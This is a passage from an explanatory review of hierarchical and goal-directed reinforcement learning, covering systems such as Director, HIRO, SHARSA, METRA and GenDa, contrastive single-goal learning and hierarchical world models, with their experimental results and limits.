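A common remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before the agent should switch. Suppose continuing to walk down a corridor is worth 0.80 and choosing again is worth 0.85. The original rule favours stopping. With a margin of 0.10, the rule favours continuing, because 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.05, which is positive. The margin produces longer options, but the designer sets it and so partly determines how long they last. Option-critic has limits even with such adjustments.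 The HIRO researchers tried several versions of it on their ant tasks, and none performed reasonably. They think the main reason is that task reward alone is a poor signal for learning to walk.

### Director

Hafner, Lee and colleagues returned to the manager-and-worker design in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), which describes a system called Director. They wanted the manager to set goals from camera images, without coordinates or hand-picked subtasks. They also wanted the worker to learn without the task's reward, as Dayan and Hinton had proposed, because a worker that receives that reward may not need the manager.

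Director's first part is a world model. It compresses the history of images into a latent state of 1,024 numbers and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. It also learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The agent can then practise on sequences that the model generates.

A manager would struggle to choose 1,024 numbers at once, so the second part, a goal autoencoder, compresses each latent state into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. This gives 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible codes. A decoder turns a code back into a full latent state. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar states well and new ones badly, so Director uses its reconstruction error as a measure of novelty.

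The manager picks a code every eight steps. It learns to maximise the task's reward plus a bonus for novelty, with a tenth of the weight. The worker sees the current latent state s and the decoded goal g, and receives the reward

(g / m) · (s / m), where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s

The reward equals the cosine between the state vector and the goal vector when they have the same length. If the state vector points in the right direction but is half as long as the goal, the reward is 0.5, so the worker has to match the goal's length as well as its direction to earn the full reward.

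Director's manager and worker both learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps, which include only two of the manager's choices. Learned value estimates stand in for later rewards. Because the current manager and worker generate these sequences, the manager never learns from an outdated worker's behaviour, and Director needs no relabelling.

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on two sets of tasks with very little reward. In the first, an ant robot had to find a fixed spot in a maze using only a first-person camera and sensor readings from its own body, and it received reward only while touching the goal. DreamerV2, a flat agent with a similar world model, succeeded only in the smallest of four mazes. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an added drive to explore, made some progress, but its movements were so chaotic that the robot often flipped over. Director learned to reach the goal reliably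 in all four mazes.

In the second set of tasks, Pin Pad, the agent moves a square across coloured pads and earns ten points only for completing the correct sequence. DreamerV2 sometimes found the sequence with three pads. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed with six, whereas Director found the sequence at every number of pads tested, up to six. The paper reports these results as learning curves over five runs, without a table of final scores.

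The worker received no task reward in any of these tests. It also received none in the standard version of Director, which Hafner and colleagues ran on 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, among others. Director still learned many of these tasks, but it didn't fully match DreamerV2. Adding the task reward to the worker's reward, at half the weight of the goal reward, closed the gap. Some tasks evidently need details of movement that a goal every eight steps is too coarse to convey.

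The world model can turn the manager's goals into pictures. In one maze, the goals showed a purple wall halfway through, then the reward object, then the wall behind it. This last goal got the robot to step onto the object. In *Pong*, the goal was a higher number on the scoreboard. In *Crafter*, a survival game, the goals showed more wood and a pickaxe in the inventory and, at nightfall, a small cave or island where the player could hide. Hafner and colleagues picked none of these goals in advance. However, the pictures are selected examples, and people easily find meaning in such images. The worker's reward comes entirely from the goals, which is better evidence that they steer its behavior.

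### How much of the benefit is exploration

None of this proves that the agents succeeded *because* their goals formed a hierarchy. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) had already investigated the source of HIRO's advantage and considered four possible benefits. Choosing goals that last several steps might make learning easier or exploration better, and so might choosing goals that are more meaningful than joint movements.

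The experiments used four ant tasks, and the manager's goals were horizontal coordinates. HIRO normally treats ten steps as one decision, both when it acts and when it learns from the results. The researchers varied the number of steps separately for exploration and for learning. For learning, any number above one was enough, and longer stretches brought no clear gain. For exploration, longer stretches helped in three of the four tasks, but even an agent that set a new goal at every step made some progress, while flat agents made hardly any.

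Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent beside HIRO, drawing 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If HIRO's advantage came from learning in terms of goals, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. It came close to HIRO on all the tasks, apart from a slight drop in the maze. This held as long as its value estimates added up the rewards over several steps (three worked best) before relying on a prediction.

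The researchers then tried to make flat agents explore well without a manager. One method, Explore & Exploit, alternates between a policy trained on the task's reward and a policy trained to reach randomly generated goals. Another, Switching Ensemble, trains five policies on the task's reward and picks one at random to act every few steps. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in the maze with a block to push, and Switching Ensemble fell short in the task where the ant clears a block from its path.

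Explore & Exploit shows that good performance is weak evidence of a hierarchy. Its goals are random, so they serve no higher goal and fail the subordination test, yet they helped almost as much as HIRO's learned ones. Nachum and colleagues studied only two-level systems with fixed durations on one family of tasks, and did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks. Director, a later system, also depended on exploration in the ant mazes, which it could not learn without the manager's novelty bonus.

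### When there is nothing to explore

Hierarchies also help agents that never explore, so exploration cannot fully explain their benefit. Zhou and Kao (2025) start from this puzzle in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, a two-level method called HIQL does far better than most flat methods at reaching distant goals, without adding up rewards over several steps.

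Nearby subgoals help partly because of discounting. Suppose reaching a goal is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a bad move wastes two steps. If the goal is 500 steps away, the move reduces the value by only about 0.00013, which any error in the estimate will hide. If a subgoal is 20 steps away, the move reduces the value by about 0.016, more than a hundred times as much, so the worker can tell good moves from bad ones.

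Zhou and Kao tested whether evaluating each move by its value for reaching a subgoal would let a flat policy match a hierarchical one. In a large ant maze, their policy reached the goal 55 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a similar flat method and 90 per cent for the hierarchical method HIQL. They attribute the remaining gap to the recorded data used for training. A recorded move is usually a good way to reach the agent's position a moment later, but seldom a good way to reach a distant place chosen afterwards.

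Their solution, SAW, keeps these advantages during training and drops the hierarchy afterwards. It first trains a short-range policy on nearby goals. It then trains a flat policy, which produces no subgoals, to pursue a distant goal by imitating how the short-range policy would act if its goal were a state slightly later in the recording. The closer that state brings the agent to the distant goal, the more weight it gets in training. For the delivery robot, a recording that leads into the lobby would count far more than one that leads into a cupboard.

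SAW had a higher average success rate than HIQL on 14 of 20 sets of recordings, and was at most three percentage points lower on the other six. The table shows some of the harder cases and includes a flat method that learns values the same way as SAW but uses no subgoals.

| Task | Flat, no subgoals | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2% | 49% | 46% |
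| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Ant with camera, giant maze | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1% | 3% | 4% |

A different flat method, based on contrastive learning, reached 47 per cent in the giant maze with a camera, far above both. So an agent doesn't need a manager when it acts, at least on these tasks. But SAW still depends on subgoals during training, and the designers decide how far ahead the short-range goals lie.

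In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would make hierarchy unnecessary. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount, and gave the agents exact state information instead of images. None of four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely when a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved some results but did not master the tasks.

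They think the length of the tasks causes the problem through two separate effects. The first is on value estimates. A one-step method estimates the value of each state from its estimate for the next, so errors accumulate. They demonstrated this with a "combination lock", a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. With 4,096 states, a one-step learner has to pass information back through about 4,096 estimates, while a learner that takes 64 steps at a time needs only about 64. The one-step learner's errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning gave little or no improvement.

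The second effect concerns the policy. Even with perfect values, a flat policy has to learn which small movement suits each combination of situation and distant goal, and that can be very complicated. A two-level policy divides this problem between its levels.

When Park and colleagues shortened only the chain of value estimates and kept a flat policy, results improved on many tasks. A two-level policy with no value learning improved a different set, including the task with eight cubes, where it was hard to achieve any success without such a split. Their method, SHARSA, combines the shorter chain with a two-level policy. The upper level proposes several subgoals that resemble states in the recordings and picks the one with the highest estimated value, and the lower level imitates recorded ways of getting there. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, though they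 did not master them all.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hierarchy only helps agents explore. It does not contradict Zhou and Kao, because SAW also shortens the horizon in training, and they did not test it on eight cubes or with a billion steps. It is unclear whether a flat policy trained with SAW could arrange eight cubes. The 4 per cent it scored with three cubes is not encouraging, although it had far less data.

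Shortening the horizon also has a drawback. SHARSA relies on the recorded behaviour being close to ideal over short stretches. If every courier in the recordings stops to chat at the lift, a method that looks ten steps ahead may include the chat in its estimate of how long the trip takes. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three structural ways in which a shortened horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy.

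### What the agents learned and what their designers fixed

The systems differ most in how much of the subgoals' content they learned. They are much more alike in what their designers supplied.

| System | Learned | Levels | Duration of a goal or option | Top-level objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeUdal Networks | Directions in a learned space | Two | Horizon of ten steps | Game's reward, supplied |
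| HIRO | Which positions to aim for | Two | Fixed number of steps | Task's reward, supplied |
| Option-critic | The options' behaviour and when to stop | Two | Learned, often adjusted by a cost | Task's reward, supplied |
| Director | Which states to aim for, and a code for them | Two | Eight steps | Task's reward and a novelty bonus, supplied |
| SHARSA | Which recorded kinds of state to aim for | Two | Fixed number of steps | Goal, supplied with each task |

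Hierarchical Actor-Critic reached three levels, but Hafner and colleagues note that its designers defined the goal space by hand for each task. Option-critic came closest to learning its own timescales, but it is also the system whose levels tend to vanish. These two facts are probably related, because reward alone gives an agent no reason to keep a goal for any particular length of time if a flat policy can earn just as much.

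Director provides the strongest evidence for learned subgoals, but it passes the duration test only because its designers fixed how often the manager chooses a goal. In the ant mazes, the robot acts 50 times a second and the manager chooses a goal every eight steps, or every 0.16 seconds. The manager can choose a goal that is much further away, and it may choose the same goal many times in a row. As training went on, it used fewer intermediate goals and more distant ones. It may therefore have learned to pursue goals for longer than the fixed interval, but Hafner and colleagues did not measure how long it kept the same goal.

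The Director experiments also did not block a route halfway through a task, which would have tested subordination. Director's design would allow it to pass such a test, because the manager can, within eight steps, replace a goal that has become useless, and the worker, which has no information about the task, will follow the new one.

It is less clear whether these agents form the top-level goal themselves. Director's manager learns from the task's reward, but it need not represent the goal its choices serve. The experimenter gives SHARSA an explicit top-level goal and holds it constant throughout the task, so the agent doesn't have to form or maintain that goal itself. SHARSA's training recordings also came from scripted routines that picked up cubes and put them down at random, so the short movements it learned to combine were already purposeful, and only their arrangement into longer tasks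 was new.

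## Experiments in which agents learn skills and goals without reward

The agents in the manager-and-worker experiments all learned from a task. Researchers have also let agents practise without one, which is the clearest example of the three kinds of unsupervised experience. These agents usually still compute a reward, but they use a formula that their designers wrote without a particular task in mind.

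### Skills that an observer can tell apart

One such formula comes from DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a 2018 method by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill code z at random and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, sees the states that the agent visits and guesses the code. At each state s the policy earns

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

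where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code and p(z) is the chance of drawing that code. Code 3 might come to mean the east wing and code 7 the lobby. As Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain, this reward pushes up a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, the same quantity that the information-geometry theorem is about.

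Skills that differ only slightly can earn almost the maximum reward. With ten equally likely codes, the reward cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.30. If the robot stands still and raises its hand one centimetre higher for each code, the discriminator can learn to identify the code from the hand's height. Once it gives the true code a probability of 0.99, the reward is already 2.29. Learning to cross the building would add at most 0.01. Mutual information also stays the same if all distances are stretched or shrunk, so the objective does not reward going farther. In a simulation with a robot arm and an object to push, DIAYN learned skills that moved the gripper but not the object.

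### Skills that travel

Later methods reward the agent for covering distance. They learn a map φ that turns each state into a point in a small space, and treat the skill code z as a direction in that space. A step from s to s′ earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

When the terms are summed over an episode, the middle ones cancel and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, how far the agent has travelled in the direction z between the first state and the last. Inflating every distance in the map would make this sum arbitrarily large, so each method limits how far apart φ may place two states, and the choice of limit determines which states count as far apart.

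The first of these methods, LSD, used ordinary distance between states, which treats a centimetre of arm movement the same as a centimetre of object movement, although arms are easier to move. Park, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a learned distance that is larger for transitions the current skills rarely produce. If distance were simply the negative logarithm of a transition's probability, a transition with probability 0.9 would have length 0.11, and one with probability 0.01 would have length 4.6. Once the agent has learned to wave its arm, it gains less from waving than from pushing the object. Their agent learned to move the object in several directions without anyone pointing the object out.

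METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine published in 2024, measures distance between states in time steps. States one step apart can be at most one unit apart on its learned map of states, so the distance between any two states on the map can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A robot that ends its episode three steps from where it began can receive a total reward of at most 3, however much it moved in between, while one that ends 200 steps away can receive up to 200.

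Distance-based methods still waste effort learning the same skill in different directions. Walking north and walking east differ only by a right-angle turn, but an agent that doesn't know this has to learn both. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) build this symmetry into the agent, so that rotating the code for a skill rotates the behaviour. They report wider exploration and faster learning of later tasks than with a strong distance-based method. However, the designers supply the knowledge that directions are interchangeable.

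A different problem appears when the agent learns from stored experience. Code 7 may have sent the agent north last week and send it east now, while the memory still holds last week's walks under the label 7. HIRO had to deal with a similar moving target, and Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, use a similar remedy. Their system, GenDa, relabels each stored episode with the direction the agent actually went, according to the current map. They also found that METRA's skills depended on the robot's position. When they moved the starting point of a policy that had always practised from the same spot, it behaved differently under the same code. GenDa therefore withholds information already in the map φ, such as absolute position, from the policy, which is left mainly with the state of the robot's own body.

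To test whether the skills were useful, the researchers froze them and trained a controller to choose codes, each of which ran for a fixed number of steps. The controller received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and had only 20,000 steps to learn. The table shows average success over four runs for simulated robots given exact state information. CSF is another recent distance-based method.

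| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |
| Four-legged robot, fixed start | 50% | 81% | 78% |
| Four-legged robot, random start | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, random start | 0% | 0% | 53% |

The random starting positions make the largest difference. METRA does well when the four-legged robot starts where it practised and almost never succeeds elsewhere, which suggests that it learned routes more than ways of walking. GenDa's results in the mazes vary a good deal between runs. Park, Oh and colleagues also concede that rewarding distance favours large movements and hinders delicate ones, so a robot trained this way might cross a lobby easily but struggle to turn a door handle.

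These results are limited as evidence for a hierarchy of goals in the same way as the manager-and-worker experiments. The upper level learned from a task's reward, and the designers set how long each skill lasted. Practice without reward gave the upper level a set of movements to choose from, but no movement was a means to another until the agent was given a task.

### Why people are labelling skills again

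Diversity and distance don't distinguish useful from useless behaviour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) defined relevant behaviours for several simulated robots, such as walking, running and jumping, as those needed in later tasks. When they randomly picked short stretches of practice to label, only 15 per cent of the stretches from a four-legged robot and 2 per cent of those from a one-legged hopper showed a relevant behaviour.

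In one method, a person watches a stretch of behaviour and either names its type or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels, and the agent earns extra reward for behaviour that the network assigns to the intended type. Part of each skill code specifies that type, which stops the agent from learning, for example, many ways to run but none to jump. Earlier methods asked people which of two behaviours they preferred, but such comparisons become less informative as the number of types grows, whereas labels do not. Skills trained with labels usually did better on later tasks than those from methods without feedback, and as few as 40 labels gave some benefit before any further training.

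Most of this feedback came from a program that simulated a person. In the one test with people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for a point moving around a circular room. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30 per cent of the time, but the resulting skills looked much the same. The larger issue for the origin test is that the method relies on people to say which skills are meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues accept that their agent learns only skills that make sense to humans, and regard this as desirable, which it probably is for someone who wants a useful robot.

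### Agents that choose what to practise

An agent can have many skills without having any goals. Colas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intrinsic motivation. Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for surprise, novelty or better predictions, and involves no representation of a goal. Competence-based motivation rewards an agent for achieving goals it has set itself. They call agents with competence-based motivation autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

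An autotelic agent needs a goal space, which is the set of goals it can represent, such as positions, images to match, or sentences like "find a red object or a wooden one". It also needs a way to check whether it has succeeded and a rule for picking the next goal. Picking at random wastes time on goals the agent has already mastered or can never reach. Many agents therefore choose goals using learning progress, the recent change in how often they succeed at a goal.

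Suppose the delivery robot can practise on three doors. It opens the first 98 per cent of the time, as it did last week. The second is welded shut, so the robot's success rate there has stayed at zero. The third has a stiff handle, and the robot's success rate has risen from 20 to 45 per cent. Learning progress is zero for the first two doors and 25 percentage points for the third, so the robot practises on the third until it stops improving. The same rule leads a curious robot away from the screen of random static, because its predictions of static never improve.

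Measuring progress separately for each goal becomes impractical when there are many thousands of goals. MAGELLAN, which Gaven, Carta and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates the learning progress of a language model that acts in a text-based world. The goals are sentences about picking things up, growing plants and raising animals. The model learns to predict its chance of success from the sentence, and the system estimates progress by comparing this prediction with an older copy's. Because goals with similar meanings get similar predictions, practice at growing one plant changes the estimate for plants the agent has never tried to grow. Of the agents compared in the experiments, only the one with MAGELLAN mastered the full range of goals, including when the researchers replaced goals during training.

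MAGELLAN chose from goals that its designers had provided, and it received a signal from the environment when it succeeded. Its language model had also learned from human text what plants and animals are. The agent worked out for itself the order in which to practise the goals. Some of these goals depend on others, since an animal needs food, so the easier ones tend to come first. But an agent guided by learning progress would choose an easier goal even if it didn't help with any other goal, as long as the agent was improving at it. A robot that practises opening doors because it is getting better at it has a goal, but that goal serves only the general aim of improving.

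### Sutton's OaK proposal

In 2025, Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, presented OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), a design that would connect an agent's self-made subgoals to a larger purpose. The agent constructs features, which are measurable properties of its situation, and sets itself a subtask for each promising feature, which is to bring it about. For each subtask, it learns an option and then a model that predicts where the option leads and how much reward it collects on the way. The agent then plans with these models. New features can build on old ones, so the process could in principle keep producing longer and more abstract options.

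The agent in OaK has one overall reward throughout, so OaK is not reward-free, and the subtasks take that reward into account. If being at the lift is a feature, the robot learns to get to the lift while losing as little ordinary reward as possible, with a bonus for ending there. It would avoid a route on which it would drop the parcel down the stairs. When planning, the agent would then choose among options by what they contribute to the overall reward, which is close to what the subordination test requires.

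Sutton and colleagues had already tested the middle of this sequence, from subtask to option to model to planning, in small grid worlds with features they supplied. Their options were more useful for planning there than options aimed only at bottlenecks or derived from the graph's eigenvectors. Sutton presented OaK as a whole as a vision. It requires deep networks that can keep learning indefinitely without losing old abilities, and a reliable way to invent good features, and he regarded both problems as unsolved. The origin test depends most on inventing features, because the features determine which subgoals the agent can have.

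### More than two levels

Almost all the systems so far have two levels because their designers built two. The clustering method of Evans and Şimşek (2023) derives the number from the environment. It begins with the graph of states and looks for clusters with many connections inside and few between them. The score for a division into clusters, called modularity, is

Q = Σ [ L / m − (d / 2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the clusters. L is the number of connections inside a cluster, m is the number in the whole graph, and d counts the connections of each state in the cluster and adds them up. The second term is roughly the share of connections that would fall inside the cluster by chance. Take two rooms of three states each, with every state in a room connected to the other two and a single connection between the rooms. There are seven connections in all. Treating the rooms as two clusters gives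 a score of 0.36, while putting everything in one cluster gives 0.

The algorithm starts with each state in its own cluster and moves states into neighbouring clusters as long as the score rises. It then treats each cluster as a single point and repeats the process, producing a coarser level each time, until the score stops improving. In an office building, the levels might correspond to desks, rooms and floors. At each level the agent has skills for moving from one cluster to the next, and higher-level skills are made up of lower-level ones. Nobody specifies the number of levels or how long the skills last. This comes closer to the origin test than Director does, but the method needs a graph of individual states and was tested in small environments such as grid worlds and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Like bottlenecks, the clusters are only candidate subgoals until the agent has a task.

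*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSD, a method for finding a hierarchy of skills in recordings of behaviour. HiSD first cuts each recording into segments by assigning every frame to one of K skills. It favours assignments in which similar-looking frames share a skill and the skill seldom changes from one frame to the next. It then replaces each segment, whatever its length, with a single symbol, so that the recording becomes a string of symbols.

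In the second stage, the Sequitur algorithm compresses the strings. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol, and it discards any new symbol that it uses only once. Suppose a recording reads "wood, bench, pickaxe, stone, wood, bench, pickaxe, wood, bench". Sequitur replaces "wood, bench" with A. "A, pickaxe" then occurs twice, so Sequitur replaces it with B. The recording is now "B, stone, B, A", with A nested inside B. The number of levels of nesting depends on how much the behaviour repeats.

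Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on 500 recordings per task from Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game, and 500 from Minecraft. They compared HiSD's segments with labels that a program derived from events in the game, such as a new item in the inventory. The overlap in the table is the number of frames that both labellings assign to a skill, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over skills. The last two columns give the number of different trees needed to describe all the recordings, first with the game's labels and then with HiSD's.

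| Task | Overlap, HiSD | Overlap, better of two earlier methods | Trees, game's labels | Trees, HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 63% | 76% | 9 | 9 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 45% | 1 | 36 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% | 32% | 7 | 47 |
| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 38% | 14% | 151 | 500 |
| Minecraft, 44 kinds of skill | 31% | 14% | 293 | 500 |

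The earlier methods were given more information, including records of the agent's actions and the correct order of the subtasks, but HiSD did better on all but the simplest of these tasks. In Minecraft, though, it needed a different tree for every recording, because Sequitur treats two strings as different even if only one segment is mistaken.

The hierarchies also helped a new agent learn. For each skill that HiSD had found, Harvey and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions. A controller then chose among these policies and the larger units. In Craftax, this agent learned to craft a wooden pickaxe almost perfectly within about 30,000 steps, faster than an agent with only the separate skills. An agent that chose single actions never learned to craft one. In Minecraft, the agent with the hierarchy collected a log half the time, while agents that used the game's labels did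 so every time.

The recordings came from agents that already had goals. A planning program with hand-written rules and a goal for each task produced the Craftax recordings. The Minecraft recordings came from VPT, an agent pretrained on video of the game. HiSD therefore recovers a hierarchy from behaviour that was already purposeful. Harvey and colleagues also supplied K, the maximum number of skills, although moderately overestimating it did little harm.

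The recovered units may not work as goals. Under Uithol and colleagues' distinction, a grammar describes a part–whole hierarchy, in which "B" merely consists of gathering wood, building a bench and making a pickaxe. When the new agent selects a larger unit, it carries out the parts in order. The unit contains nothing that would make the agent skip the bench if a pickaxe were already lying on the ground.

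### One goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and made that state its goal in every episode. The arm received no reward, demonstrations, easier goals or measure of its distance from the goal.

The agent learns two maps. One turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(s′). Training picks a moment from the agent's experience, a state s⁺ that really followed it some time later, and a number of unrelated states. It then raises

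log [ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(s⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(sⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over the true future and the unrelated states. This is contrastive learning, in which a network learns by telling true pairs from false ones. After training, φ(s, a) · ψ(g) is high if taking action a makes it more likely that the agent will later reach g. The policy learns to choose actions that make this number large, with some allowance for variety.

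Liu and colleagues expected the method to fail because its estimates for a goal are meaningless until the arm has reached that goal once, and the method includes nothing to make the arm explore. To measure how hard the three arm tasks were, they ran a random policy on each for 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes, and it never succeeded. The learning agent first succeeded far sooner, on average over five runs.

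| Task | Random policy | First success of the learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | None in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 episodes |
| Move a block to the other bin | None in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 episodes |
| Insert a peg into a hole | None in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 episodes |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | None in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 episodes |

The single goal worked much better than a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. It also beat a method that proposes its own subgoals halfway to the target, and a standard algorithm with a detailed reward for getting closer. These alternatives rarely reached the goal, though the subgoal method had some success in the maze.

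The skills appeared in the same order in all three arm tasks. Before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up and carry it. Along the way it also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over. The solutions differed between runs. In one run the arm pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, in another it lifted the block gently, and in a third it chose between the two depending on where the block lay. If the arm dropped the peg, it bent down and picked it up again.

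Liu and colleagues could not explain why any of this happened, but they ruled out some explanations. One was that the method works by concentrating all training on one goal. The policy also trains on other states as goals, and performance fell when they removed those goals. When they replaced the two vectors in the estimate with one network that took state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively.

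### How the arm knew where to look

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. If the contrastive training succeeds, φ(s, a) becomes the average of ψ over the states that tend to follow. The policy then maximises the average of ψ(s′) · ψ(g) over those states. So the agent behaves as though each state gave a reward equal to that state's similarity to the goal, as measured by the agent's own vectors.

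At the start of training, those vectors are almost the same for every state, so everywhere looks like the goal. Contrastive training changes this wherever the agent goes. A component that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every score and doesn't help to tell the true future from the others. If the vectors have a fixed length, training drops that component to make room for differences. The places the agent has visited therefore stop resembling the goal, while unvisited places still do. (Liu and colleagues left the lengths free in their description of the original method, so this part of the argument may not fit it exactly.)

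In the building, the lobby and the stairwell might both start with a similarity of 0.9 to the recipient's office. After the robot has wandered around the lobby for a while without finding the recipient, the lobby's similarity falls towards zero and the stairwell becomes more attractive. Once the robot reaches the office, training moves the vectors of the states on its successful route closer to the goal's vector, and the robot follows that route again.

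Bastankhah and colleagues checked this with a version that replaces the neural network with a table of one vector per state. In the Tower of Hanoi, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before its first success and more similar afterwards. A table that stored a single similarity for each pair of states, updated by the same rule, needed about 100 times as much experience. The effect therefore seems to depend on compressing the states into short vectors rather than on using a neural network.

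They also changed the vectors directly. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent was drawn to the patch and often detoured through it even on runs that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and found another route. This is good causal evidence that similarity to the goal's vector steers behaviour.

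An unreachable goal gave less consistent results. In the tabular version, an agent with an imaginary goal kept exploring from room to room. In Liu and colleagues' earlier maze experiment, an agent with an impossible goal seemed to head for it and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. Pruning visited places may work less well when a network generalizes the change to nearby places the agent hasn't tried.

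### Whether the early skills are subgoals

The order in which the arm learned reaching, pushing and grasping doesn't alone show that it formed them as short-term goals to move the block. An arm physically cannot push a block that it hasn't reached or lift one that it cannot grip, so any learner that eventually moves the block, by any method, will have to acquire these abilities in roughly this order.

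The order also unfolds over thousands of training episodes, whereas a subgoal has to operate within one episode. An agent with the subgoal of grasping a block would represent "block in hand" as a condition to bring about, work towards it, and abandon it if the block were already in the right bin. Bastankhah and colleagues write of a "curriculum of subgoals", but they demonstrate a changing measure of similarity to one goal. An agent that always moves towards whatever most resembles that goal will pass through intermediate states without selecting any of them as a means.

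The agent's detours through the altered patch support the same conclusion. The agent went there because the patch looked like the goal. Going there did not help it reach the real goal, so an agent that treated the patch as a means would have had no reason to visit it.

The run in which the arm chose between flicking and lifting is more suggestive, since it looks like substituting one means for another, which Cooper and Shallice emphasised. So does picking up the dropped peg. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of recovery by moving the object by up to five centimetres along each axis partway through an episode. The arm often still succeeded, though less reliably than when they moved the object at the start. But training had probably covered many such positions, because an arm that explores this much will constantly drop and knock things. A flat policy that has learned a good action for each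 position would also recover. The arm also persists partly because the experimenters give the policy the goal as an input at every step.

A more direct test would be to find a representation of "block in hand" in the network that becomes active before the arm grasps anything, then change it and see whether the arm acts differently. Bastankhah and colleagues' interventions altered how places compared with the final goal, so they do not show whether the network has such a representation or acts on it.

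## Experiments with world models that predict over several timescales

Subgoals are easier to find in agents that plan with a world model than in Liu and colleagues' robot arm, because the planner explicitly computes each subgoal as a predicted state. In 2026, researchers built several such agents with two or more levels and trained them on recordings without any reward.

### LeCun's proposal

In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun published a position paper on how machines might learn to plan. He wanted machines to act on intrinsic objectives rather than external rewards, according to a summary by Wollowski (2024) that shares the paper's title, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Another summary, *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), lists the three challenges LeCun raised, including how a machine can learn to represent what it perceives and plans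 at several levels of abstraction and on several timescales.

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns each image into a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter. A hierarchical JEPA would stack several of these models. The lowest would predict the near future in detail, and the higher ones would predict further ahead in less detail.

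The proposal left open how to train such a stack and how to plan with it. Slides by LeCun (2024) still listed hierarchical planning among the things AI was missing. Most of the JEPA world models that followed had one latent space and one timescale.

### Planning with a single world model

A planner of this kind starts from a picture of the goal. An encoder turns the current picture and the goal picture into latent states z₁ and g. The planner then searches for the actions a₁ to aₕ that minimise

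‖F(a₁, …, aₕ; z₁) − g‖

where F is the state that the world model predicts after those actions and the bars measure distance. One common search method tries random sequences, keeps the ones that end closest to the goal, and then tries variations on those. The agent carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again. It needs no reward, because the distance to the goal picture tells it which plan is better.

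*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University and elsewhere, identifies two situations in which this method fails. One is a long task, where errors compound because the model predicts each state from its own previous prediction. If each prediction makes the existing error 10 per cent larger and adds 1 millimetre, the error grows from 1 millimetre after one prediction to about 36 millimetres after 16. A model that predicts the same moment in one step is more accurate if its error is smaller than 36 millimetres.

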